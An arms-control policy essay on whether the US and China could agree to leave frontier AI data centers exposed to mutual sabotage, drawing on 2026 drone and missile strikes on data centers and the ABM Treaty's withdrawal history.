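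Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Physical limits like these are easier to check than a model's abilities. An exposure agreement would have the same advantage, because a satellite can photograph the digging of a bunker. But Abecassis would prevent large concentrations of compute, while an exposure agreement would keep compute concentrated so that a rival could disable it.

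Sabotage might fail. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. He notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both kept advancing, although he admitted the sample was small.

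Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, since it makes progress harder and steers the rival away from the riskiest methods. That is a reasonable defense of sabotage, but it is a weaker claim than the claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

A successful attack could be worse than a failed one because it might provoke nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that US nuclear policy in 2018 left open that response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would have to consider the risk before disabling an American project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that both a deterrence regime and an unrestrained race raise the danger of escalation. It predicts that a deterrence regime would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a state needs to build advanced AI.

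Delaney tried to put numbers on the whole argument:

- He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months.
- If both held, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

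Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step it requires is fairly likely. A treaty that kept data centers exposed would mainly raise the second probability. Even at 90 percent, the product would be only about 38 percent.

### What the United States and China are discussing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but their announced agenda doesn't mention hardening data centers or keeping them exposed. China announced an AI dialogue after the Beijing summit of May 2026, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"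 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also mentions a communication channel for AI incidents.

Describing the American aims on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

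Even the incident channel was still vague a week later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Governments that have not settled these details are a long way from agreeing on physical limits such as how thick a data center's roof may be.

### A minimal exposure agreement

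The following hypothetical agreement between two AI powers borrows its structure from the ABM Treaty. The limit of ten sites is only illustrative.

1. Each party declares every data center above an agreed size. It trains its most capable AI systems and runs large-scale automated AI research only at declared sites, and it does not conceal them from the other party's satellites.
2. Neither party hardens a declared site. This rules out air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and construction underground or underwater, but permits guards, fences and defenses against hackers.
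3. Neither party uses more than ten sites for this work, and all of them are far from cities.
4. Either party may propose amendments at any time. It may also withdraw on six months' notice under a supreme-interests clause worded like the ABM Treaty's.

The agreement does not limit cybersecurity because an inspector could hardly tell a defense against criminals from a defense against a rival government. But if good cybersecurity prevents the milder forms of sabotage, a rival is left with physical attack, which is more likely to start a war.

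These provisions bar each party from making its data centers much harder to attack, but they do not give either party permission to attack. Like the ABM Treaty's ban on a nationwide defense, the ban on hardening applies regardless of who the attacker is, so a party could not install air defenses at a declared site even to stop a terrorist's drone.

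## Who besides a rival AI power threatens data centers, and how are owners responding?

In 2026 Iran, Ukraine and Russia all attacked data centers. None of them is an AI power, so each would be a third party to an exposure agreement between the United States and China. There is much less evidence about terrorists and saboteurs. Governments and companies have started to protect their sites, but they have planned far more protection than they have built.

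### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March its drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing and storage to other companies. Amazon told its customers that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

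Recovery was slow and incomplete. Amazon groups its data centers into "availability zones", which it keeps separate so that a failure in one doesn't have to stop the others. On September 15 it announced that it had permanently lost customer data in one Emirati zone and in every zone in Bahrain, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Six months after the strikes, it was still trying to recover data from two more Emirati zones. Amazon also said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies they could still reach. The lasting harm fell on Amazon and on customers who had kept everything in one place.

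Iran then threatened a more important site, Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that will draw one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Emirati company G42 is building it with American partners, including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that called the site a potential target and showed a map of it, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites two people who confirmed the location, which had not been public.

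In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran is not known to have hit Stargate UAE, but after March the threat was credible. Martin thinks that neither Amazon nor the other American cloud companies in the region can reasonably promise customers that there won't be another attack. Iran could not strike a data center in Virginia this way, because even its longest-range missiles fall far short of the American mainland.

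### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine and other services such as taxis, food delivery, payments and cloud storage. Ukrainian drones hit three of its six main data centers on October 8, 9 and 11. Two shut down and the third lost several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Russians had trouble calling taxis, paying for things and reading their email. Banks, retailers and government agencies that relied on Yandex also had outages.

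Yandex had prepared for the loss of one data center by regularly running drills in which it switched off one of its six and moved the work to the others. If all six were the same size and equally busy, losing one would add 20 percent to the load on each of the other five, which they could handle with a little spare capacity. The load on the remaining sites would double if three were lost. The real situation was slightly better because the third site was only partly out of action, but Yandex's cloud service still went into emergency mode after the third strike.

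Spreading its operations over six sites therefore protected Yandex against accidents, but not against an enemy that could hit three of them in four days. To survive such an attack, a company needs either many more sites than the enemy can reach or a lot of idle equipment, and both are expensive.

Yandex had restored access to 97.16 percent of its customers' data within about a month, by November 10, and said it could not recover the other 2.84 percent, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that customers who had turned on automated backups lost nothing.

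Replacing the equipment will take longer. Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) cites people in the industry who thought it could take up to six months. The three data centers also housed Yandex's supercomputers, which use Nvidia chips that Martin says Russia will struggle to replace. Losing the chips matters more for AI than losing the data, which a company can cheaply copy to another site before an attack.

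In the week after the Yandex strikes, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. By October 26, five Russian data centers had been struck, according to Radio Svoboda (2026), the Russian service of RFE/RL.

Ukraine called the Yandex strikes a response to Russian attacks on its data centers. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* that a Russian strike in July had damaged a major data center in Kyiv and forced several internet providers to suspend some or all of their service. Both sides now seem to treat data centers much as they treat power stations and oil refineries.

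None of the sites that Iran, Ukraine and Russia hit was a leading American or Chinese training center. A Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, and Martin expects the strikes on Yandex to have minimal effect on the global race. The attackers were also governments at war, with many drones and a strong motive to use them.

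Still, the attacks are good evidence that big data centers are fragile, as supporters of MAIM claim. Iran and Ukraine are much weaker than the United States or China, and each put several data centers out of action for weeks or months without using nuclear weapons or losing a pilot. But both hit targets in their own regions, so the attacks are weak evidence that an outsider could do the same deep inside the United States or China.

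### Terrorists, extremists and saboteurs

The most direct case of a non-state threat in 2026 is an alleged plot in Israel. On September 17, prosecutors charged a man with preparing a terrorist attack on a server facility in Ra'anana belonging to the technology company Amdocs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man charged with plotting terror attack on Ra'anana data center*. They allege that he chose it because he thought damaging it would hurt Israel politically and economically, and that he had visited it as a volunteer with the fire service. The indictment doesn't allege that he placed an explosive there, and at least one of his experiments failed, according to prosecutors. He has not been convicted, and even if all the allegations are true, he was one amateur whom police caught before he carried out an attack.

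The year's other well-known incidents involved people's homes. On April 6 somebody fired 13 shots into the house of Indianapolis councilor Ron Gibson, who had backed a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson was at home but unhurt, according to ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026). Days later a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that the suspect reportedly carried a document advocating violence against AI executives and investors. It also cautions against treating two incidents as a movement.

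Saboteurs have done more damage to power supplies than to data centers. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reviews recent violence by people who see technology itself as the enemy. It lists data centers among their main targets, but the sabotage it describes from this year cut electricity in Berlin and near the French city of Bourges. In September, German police arrested a suspect over a further series of attacks on power distribution (ABC News, *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search*, 2026). Arsonists also attacked a ground station in Poland that month for Starlink, the satellite internet service, and Turkish police made 85 arrests over the attack (DCD, *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*).

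Small groups can damage important infrastructure in countries at peace, so it is reasonable to infer that some could damage a data center, though the evidence comes from attacks on other targets. Lubrano also warns that nobody has a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks and that officials have often misclassified them. They could easily record a fire at a building site as ordinary arson. A serious attack on a large working data center would be much harder to overlook, so the lack of a well-known one in the United States or China is probably some evidence that such attacks are rare there.

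Official warnings have been more alarming than the incidents. In a December 2025 bulletin, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a police intelligence unit in Philadelphia, wrote that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin for *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The center acknowledged "a lack of specific information" about plans to attack data centers in the area. Its evidence included references to the anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune* and an unnamed internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centers.

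A similar bulletin in Virginia warned that anti-government extremists might watch technology facilities or start planning attacks on them, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. Cybersecurity professionals told Bloomberg Government that the FBI has also stepped up its contacts with data center owners (*Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, 2026). The police have good reason to warn owners before there is a plot, since a later warning may come too late. But a warning based mostly on angry posts is weak evidence that anyone is about to attack. The Soufan Center, a security think tank, found hundreds of threatening posts about AI but concluded that they were a small fraction of the discussion of AI.

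Veilleux-Lepage (2026) makes a better argument that the danger will grow. *Beyond Misuse*, an article for West Point's counterterrorism journal, argues that AI is changing jobs and institutions in ways that have led to political violence in the past. A person who loses a job to an AI system may not know whom to blame, but a data center is easy to locate. The number of data centers is also rising quickly, along with local disputes over electricity, water and noise. The article offers a theory, though, and does not predict how often violence will happen. Most opponents of data centers have used lawful means. In one American town, voters threw out all four incumbent council members on the ballot after they approved a data center.

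Putin objected in 2001 that terrorists could hardly capture an intercontinental missile. That objection does not apply to data centers, because terrorists can attack one without such a missile. So far, though, there is no record of groups successfully doing so.

### Hacking and theft

Many of the official warnings mix physical threats with cyber threats, which are a different problem. The Philadelphia bulletin refers to "a physical and cyber threat", and the FBI's outreach also covers both. Hackers have disrupted data centers. In January 2024, a Ukrainian facility that served several state-owned companies said that a cyberattack had interrupted its customers' work, according to Antoniuk.

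But thick concrete and air defenses don't stop hackers. A spy who wants to copy an AI model has no reason to blow up the data center, because he needs it to keep running. Hacking incidents, however many, would therefore support better passwords, monitoring and staff vetting, none of which the exposure agreement sketched in the previous section would limit. They would not support moving the building underground. An employee who lets in an attacker is a harder case, since the same person could help with theft or sabotage, but the obvious remedy is still better security inside the site.

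### The UAE's redesign

The most ambitious plan to protect AI data centers is in the UAE. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a campus that was to cover ten square miles of Abu Dhabi and use five gigawatts. Sources told Reuters that Emirati officials began reviewing the campus plan soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states. In September, four of the sources said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead.

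Officials are considering putting some data centers underground. They may put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast. Three sources said the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

The appeal is that a single successful attack could no longer disable all five gigawatts. Daniel Benaim, a former American official who worked on the Gulf, told Reuters that changes to harden infrastructure were "vitally necessary" and that every country in the region would look for ways to reduce the risk. Gulf governments also need to reassure investors, to whom they had long advertised the region as safe.

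Very little of this is under construction. Work on the first gigawatt began in 2025 and is expected to continue at the original site, the one in Iran's video, with some changes to protect it from air attack. The first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. Everything beyond that is still a plan, and Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to finalizing it or how it would affect the cost. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) also describes the changes as under consideration. G42 said only that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review.

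The UAE's list includes nearly everything an exposure agreement would restrict: air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, underground construction and dispersal. Officials reportedly drew it up because of Iran, but a Chinese planner looking at satellite photographs would still see American chips going into places that are much harder to attack.

### Russia's decree and its bunkers

In late August, before the Yandex strikes, Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it adequately, including from drones. It covers sectors such as energy, transport and telecommunications. According to Antoniuk, Russian media reported that the decree was also affecting data centers, especially those that serve government agencies and banks.

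Owners facing the threat of a takeover have a strong reason to spend money but little time. Russia had 181 data centers in February, with most of their capacity around Moscow and St. Petersburg, where Ukrainian drones increasingly reach. Some owners had started to protect the equipment outside their buildings by early September, and Ukraine hit Yandex about a month later.

In October the digital development ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centers from the air. They apply to planned, unfinished and existing sites, whoever owns them. The Russian state outlet Vesti (2026), citing Kommersant, describes three categories:

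| Category | What losing the site would do | Recommended location |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Disrupt key state functions for an hour or more | Preferably underground or in a bunker |
| Regional or industrial | Disrupt economically or socially important systems for four hours or more | Above ground is acceptable |
| Corporate | Cause serious losses to individual organizations | Above ground is acceptable |

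The ministry also suggests stronger structures, anti-drone nets, electronic jamming and making sites less noticeable. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) describes the bunkers as a proposal, and there is no public evidence that anyone has started digging one in response.

Bunkers make more sense for new data centers than for existing ones, because an owner can't move a finished building underground. For most of the 181, the realistic options are nets, barriers and jamming. In a leaked document, the Russian oil company Rosneft acknowledged that many such defenses could not guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris. The head of one Russian hosting company expects the new requirements to raise the industry's capital costs significantly, and customers will probably pay for much of the increase.

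### The United States and China at home

Neither AI power seems to have ordered its companies to harden AI data centers against attack. American efforts have focused on drones in general. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), trained government bodies are already allowed to track, disrupt or seize drones that pose a credible threat to critical infrastructure. They must enroll in a federal program, use approved technology and report any action within 48 hours.

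Private companies, which own most American data centers, have fewer powers. Operators of critical infrastructure "lack clear statutory authority" to detect, track and stop drones themselves, according to the text of a Senate bill introduced in April and published by the U.S. Congress. The bill would let them do so after federal training and certification. In his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Protect Critical Infrastructure from Drones* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Senator Tom Cotton, mentioned hospitals, power plants and water treatment, and did not single out data centers.

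The main argument for the bill is that the United States is so large that the police may not reach a site before a drone does, as Woods Rogers, another law firm, points out in *Senate Bill and FAA May Expand Airspace Protection and Counter Drone Options*. The argument against giving companies this power is that disabling a drone over a populated area can hurt people on the ground or bring down an innocent aircraft. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, reports that federal agencies were worried enough about civilian safety to include it in a November agreement on countering drones, which followed a surge of unauthorized flights over sensitive sites.

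These measures are modest compared with a bunker or a battery of missile interceptors. But equipment for stopping a terrorist's drone might also stop some of a rival's drones, so an exposure agreement would need to specify how much of this equipment each site could have.

China's data centers are spreading out, but apparently for commercial reasons. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that some of its big cities are losing new investment to towns and counties. TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* explains that the poor southwestern province of Guizhou attracts data centers with cool weather, cheap land and plenty of renewable power.

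A country that builds data centers in many places to save money on electricity gets some of the same protection as one that does so for fear of attack. How much protection it gets depends on whether its most advanced AI projects can use all those sites or still need one very large one. Some data centers in the United States, China and Europe are already in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. An American or Chinese inspector who found a rival's data center in such a place could not tell from the location alone whether the owner chose it for protection from terrorists, for protection from a rival or to save money.

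## Could an AI power cite outside threats to protect its data centers?

Suppose the United States and China had signed the exposure agreement sketched earlier, and one of them then wanted to put its data centers behind air defenses or inside a mountain. To leave the agreement, it would have to decide that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. It could cite threats from terrorists and small states, as the United States did in 2001, and it would have better evidence than Bush had for part of that argument.

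### The notice an AI power could send

The reasoning in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001) carries over to data centers step by step:

1. The two parties get along better than they did when they signed.
2. Other states and some armed groups have acquired drones and missiles that can wreck a data center.
3. Some of them are prepared to use these weapons, as Iran and Ukraine showed in 2026.
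4. The weapons are getting cheaper and flying farther.
5. The party must therefore protect its data centers at home, its companies' sites abroad and those of its allies.

The third step is much stronger than it was in 2001. The September 11 attacks involved no missiles, but Iran and Ukraine have attacked data centers with the kind of weapon that air defenses are designed to shoot down.

The fourth step is weaker for now, because neither country hit a data center on American or Chinese soil. But distance protects a country less than it used to. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them into Russia and attacked air bases, one more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. A small state without long-range missiles could try the same in the United States or China, though it would have to get the drones past customs and the police.

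An AI power would find it awkward to copy the first step of Bush's argument, that Russia was no longer an enemy. Two AI powers would sign an exposure agreement because each feared what the other might do with advanced AI. They could end the agreement together if that fear had gone, but if it remained, the rival would have good reason to worry about a bunker protecting the other's data centers.

The fifth step goes further than the evidence supports. The attacks on American-owned data centers were in the Gulf, so they are a good reason to protect sites there but a much weaker reason to protect sites in Virginia. Even an exception for the Gulf would be risky, because an American company could then train its best models inside an Emirati mountain. The ABM Treaty closed a similar gap by banning ABM systems abroad.

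Two governments that signed an exposure agreement now could hardly call the attacks of 2026 extraordinary later, because they would have known about them when they signed, just as Nixon knew about China's missile program in 1972. On a strict reading, a party would need something new to withdraw, such as a successful attack on its own territory, but on the looser reading that prevailed in 2001, it would only need to decide that it had a good enough reason.

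### Which protections stop whom

Some protections stop outsiders without reducing the rival's threat to the data centers, which would make an exception for outside threats easy to accept. The judgments in this table are rough and assume that the rival has modern missiles and heavy bombs.

| Protection | Against a terrorist group | Against a small state | Against a rival AI power |
|---|---|---|---|
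| Guards and fences | Stop most attackers on foot or in vehicles | Little use against drones or missiles | Stop some saboteurs but no missiles |
| Drone defenses | Stop a few drones | Stop a small raid but not a large one | Little use against missiles |
| Blast-resistant concrete | Protects chips from small bombs | Protects chips from many drones | Fails against heavy bombs |
| Dispersal | Limits the loss to one site | Limits the loss to a few sites | Greatly reduces the damage |
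| Deep burial | Stops nearly everything | Stops nearly everything | Stops most nonnuclear weapons |

Guards and fences are the easy case, and the sketched agreement already permits them. They do take away one of the rival's milder options for sabotage, because a guard who catches a terrorist might also catch a foreign agent.

Drone defenses such as nets, jammers and small interceptors would do little to stop a rival's ballistic missiles, and they aren't easy for a data center's owner to set up. Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told Vesti that data centers need this protection as much as oil refineries do, but that Russia had only recently let private companies have such equipment and they had no specialists to run it. The sites are also very large. According to Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, data centers have historically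 averaged about 100,000 square feet, and those that train the most advanced AI can be much bigger.

Concrete protects the chips, but the transformers and much of the cooling equipment usually stand outside. An attacker who hits those can still stop the work, though for less time. Suppose new transformers take four months to arrive and new chips take 18. Concrete would then cut the delay caused by a light weapon from 18 months to four. A rival with a heavy enough bomb could still destroy the chips, so the thickness of the concrete determines whether it protects them from outsiders while leaving them vulnerable to the rival.

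Dispersal is different because it doesn't stop attacks. A terrorist group that can hit one site gives the owner a reason to have a spare site or two. Spreading a project over dozens of sites mainly helps against an attacker that can hit many of them, which describes the rival much better than a terrorist group.

Dispersal can also hide a project. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that a data center with 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, is hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find one with about 10,000. They say it is unclear whether a site with 1,000 could be found, and that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A project with 100,000 chips would therefore probably stay visible if split across ten sites, but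 perhaps not if split across a hundred.

Scattering a large project across distant sites currently slows training, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that AI companies keep publishing better methods for training across separate sites. He also thinks that once AI chips have spread widely enough, governments may never regain control of them. Putting chips in hidden facilities would be easier to reverse, though still hard politically. A party that scattered its chips because of terrorists might therefore do more lasting harm to arms control than one that moved them into a bunker.

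Deep burial protects a data center from almost any attacker. In June 2025 the United States dropped 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow, Iran's buried uranium enrichment plant, and experts disputed how much damage they had done. A buried data center would be easier to disable than Fordow in one respect, because it needs enormous amounts of power and cooling, and a rival could attack the equipment that supplies them. But the chips would survive, and a government that had buried them would probably keep spare equipment underground too.

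The sketched agreement also bans underwater sites, which a party would find very hard to justify by citing terrorists. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied the requirements for training a model underwater with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. They found that power and cooling were manageable, but connecting the chips and maintaining them by hand were severe obstacles. The project made sense only for a rich state that cared more about concealment than efficiency. They consider underground sites, or sites disguised as ordinary industry, more likely ways to evade a treaty.

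### One defense, two rivals

As with missile defense, the effect of a given protection depends on how strong the rival is. Suppose an AI power has ten data centers, and two hits from missiles or large drones can disable any one of them. It then installs air defenses that stop the first ten weapons fired at each site and none after that. An attacker now needs 12 weapons per site instead of two.

| Attacker | Weapons it can fire | Sites disabled without defenses | Sites disabled with defenses |
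|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Small state | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Weaker rival | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Strong rival | 200 | 10 | 10 |

The defense serves its owner's stated purpose, because it completely stops attacks by the terrorists and the small state. The strong rival can still disable every site and have 80 weapons left over, but the weaker rival has lost almost all of its ability to threaten the sites. If the project would take six months with all ten sites and slows in proportion to the compute it loses, a strike by the weaker rival that would once have destroyed all the compute now delays the project by about three weeks.

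Even the strong rival is worse off. Disabling a single site as a warning now takes 12 missiles instead of two, which looks much more like the start of a war. The rival also has to worry that the owner will expand the defenses. If each site can intercept 40 missiles instead of ten, the rival can disable only four of the ten sites.

The weaker rival could be a major power like China. The United States has long-range bombers, and bases and submarines close to China, while China has far fewer nonnuclear weapons that can reach the American mainland. Identical air defenses at American and Chinese data centers could therefore remove much of the Chinese threat while leaving the American one mostly intact. A rule that allowed both sides the same number of interceptors might put China at a disadvantage, even though it would look fair.

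### If the rival could no longer get through

Putin stayed calm in 2001 because Russia had enough missiles to get past any defense the United States was likely to build soon. The strong rival in the example could stay calm for the same reason. China, with about 20 ICBMs, was more like the weaker rival, but it expanded its arsenal only many years later.

Russia took more than 16 years to go from Putin's calm statement to his speech about new weapons, but an AI rival probably couldn't wait that long. Russian missiles are meant for retaliation, so they serve their purpose as long as they would still work after an attack. Sabotage under MAIM has to come before the other side's project succeeds, which could happen within months once AI systems are designing their own successors. A rival that saw a bunker going up might think it had to act before the bunker was finished.

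It would then have several options, most of them bad:

- It could attack during construction, when the site is still exposed.
- It could go after something else. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, though a blockade would hurt many other countries too.
- It could threaten to use nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.
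- It could start a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.
- It could protect its own data centers in the same way and race.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a more favorable view of hardening, in which the United States would protect its projects, make their progress hard for outsiders to judge, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but "not obviously riskier" than MAIM would be without clear rules about what would provoke an attack. A government does have little reason to bomb a site that it can't damage, but only once the protection is complete, and the years of digging would be the most dangerous.

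The rival might also do nothing, either because it doesn't believe that superintelligence is close or because it fears a nuclear war more than a powerful competitor. A government that hardened its data centers would be betting on this with less evidence than Bush had about Russia.

### Four tests for a pretext

A rival that saw an AI power hardening its data centers would want to know whether that power really feared terrorists. The rival could draw four questions from the ABM record.

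**Is the threat specific?** The 2001 US withdrawal notice cited "state and non-state entities" but named no country, date or missile. An AI power that was equally vague would deserve suspicion. Its claim would be worth considering if it cited a particular attack and weapon.

**Did the decision come before the event?** Bolton was already citing Article XV in August 2001, before the September 11 attacks. If an AI power blamed an attack for its decision to put data centers underground, it would have to explain why it had ordered tunneling machines a year earlier.

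**Did the party refuse lesser measures?** By 2001 Russia was hinting that it might accept amendments, but the United States no longer wanted them. For data centers, the lesser measures would include better guards, nets, spare transformers and backups at other sites.

**Does the protection match the threat?** A small missile defense in Alaska matched the threat of a North Korean missile fairly well, but no missile defense could have stopped the September 11 hijackers. Similarly, putting nets over a data center matches a threat from small drones, but building it in a tunnel under 100 meters of rock doesn't.

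The plan to protect data centers in the UAE is a useful case for trying out these tests, although the UAE has signed no exposure agreement. The plan does well on the first two tests because officials reportedly began their review after Iran had fired at the country. It does reasonably well on the fourth because Iran has both ballistic missiles and drones, and thick concrete helps against both. The third is harder to judge because officials are considering jammers and mountain sites at the same time, and outsiders don't know whether jammers alone would have satisfied them.

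The Emirati fear of Iran is probably genuine, but China would find the finished network just as hard to disable as if the Emirates had built it with China in mind. The tests can show that a government is making excuses, but not that an honest government's bunker is harmless.

Early planning is only weak evidence of bad faith, because a responsible government prepares before an attack. Bush, for example, could fairly have said that a missile defense takes years to build. A cynical government can also plan quietly and wait for an attack it can use as a justification. As data centers multiply, somebody will probably attack one eventually.

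The fourth test is the most useful because it depends least on motives. A rival can photograph a tunnel entrance and compare it with the threat the owner describes, even though it can't read the owner's cabinet minutes.

### Can a state leave its industry open to terrorists?

Many people will find such an agreement absurd. A government would have to tell its citizens that any fanatic with a drone could destroy a $30 billion data center because it had promised a rival not to defend it. The first successful attack would probably end the agreement, whether or not lawyers thought it was valid grounds for withdrawal.

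Third-party threats are a stronger objection to limits on defending data centers than they were to limits on missile defense, at least where terrorists are concerned. Nixon could expect the threat of retaliation to deter China, but that threat does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die or to escape unidentified. The ABM Treaty did leave American cities open to any Chinese missile that might one day reach them, while an exposed data center far from any city puts far fewer lives at risk.

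The argument for citing outside threats is weaker when those threats come from small states, because they have territory and governments that an AI power can punish. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, to attacks on its AI systems and infrastructure. Officials would keep most of the detailed policy secret and give adversaries a shorter, vaguer version. This could give a country like Iran a reason to hesitate without changing the data centers' physical defenses. But it might not work. Iran hit an American company's data centers while the United States was already bombing Iran, and sanctions are a small threat to a government in that position.

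An agreement could also protect the public by covering fewer buildings. People need payments, email and hospital records to keep working, but those services don't have to run where new models are trained. If the limits applied only to sites that train the most capable systems or run large-scale automated AI research, the owner could harden all its other sites as much as it liked. The two kinds of work would have to stay apart, and Martin notes that some data centers do both, including two of the Yandex sites that Ukraine struck. The rival would also need inspectors to make sure that nobody was training a frontier model in the hardened buildings.

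The remaining loss of expensive equipment and time is serious, and it would be foolish to accept it when a net and a few jammers could prevent it. The objection is therefore a good reason to relax the sketched agreement's ban on all air defenses and allow enough equipment to stop a handful of drones. It doesn't justify a bunker, because terrorists have shown no ability to destroy a site with good guards and drone defenses.

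### Writing the exception in advance

If the parties expect this argument, they can address it in the treaty text rather than leave it to the exit clause, though the options are more complicated than they look.

The agreement could allow each site protection up to a stated level, such as enough to stop a truck bomb at the fence and five drones each carrying 20 kg of explosives. The 1997 demarcation agreements similarly limited the speed and range of test targets. Inspectors could count jammers and interceptors and measure walls during construction. Software would be harder to inspect, because an update could make the same interceptors much more effective.

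This works only while outsiders are clearly weaker than the rival. Suppose the small state in the example triples its arsenal to 30 weapons, and the owner raises its defenses to stop all 30 at any one site. The rival, with only 20 weapons, can then no longer disable any site. No stated level of defense would protect a site from the small state while leaving it open to the rival.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let a party build extra ships against an outsider if it notified the other parties, which could then match the increase. This kept the balance between them. A similar rule for data centers would undermine the balance, because the agreement depends on each side being able to disable the other's projects. If one party buried a site and the other responded by burying one of its own, each would be less able to disable the other's projects.

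A cap on hardened sites would help. If each party had ten sites and could harden no more than two, the other party could still reach the remaining eight. But a government would put its most important project in the two hardened sites, so the agreement would have to keep frontier training out of them. It might be better for a party that hardens a site to compensate the other side by letting its inspectors in, which would at least reduce the fear of what was going on inside.

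Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic way to discourage withdrawal, though their draft doesn't include it. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. In principle this solves the whole problem, because the owner could bury its data centers deep enough to protect them from terrorists and small states, and the rival could still disable the chips.

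In practice, agreeing to a kill switch would be frightening. It is cheaper and easier to use than a missile, so a rival might use it at the start of any crisis, even one unrelated to superintelligence. If the chips also ran an army's systems, their owner would be giving the rival a way to disarm that army. Hackers might find the switch, giving outsiders the access that the bunker had denied them. The owner might also secretly disconnect it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

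Another suggestion is to put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. But moving chips abroad can bring them within range of the host country's enemies, as in the Gulf.

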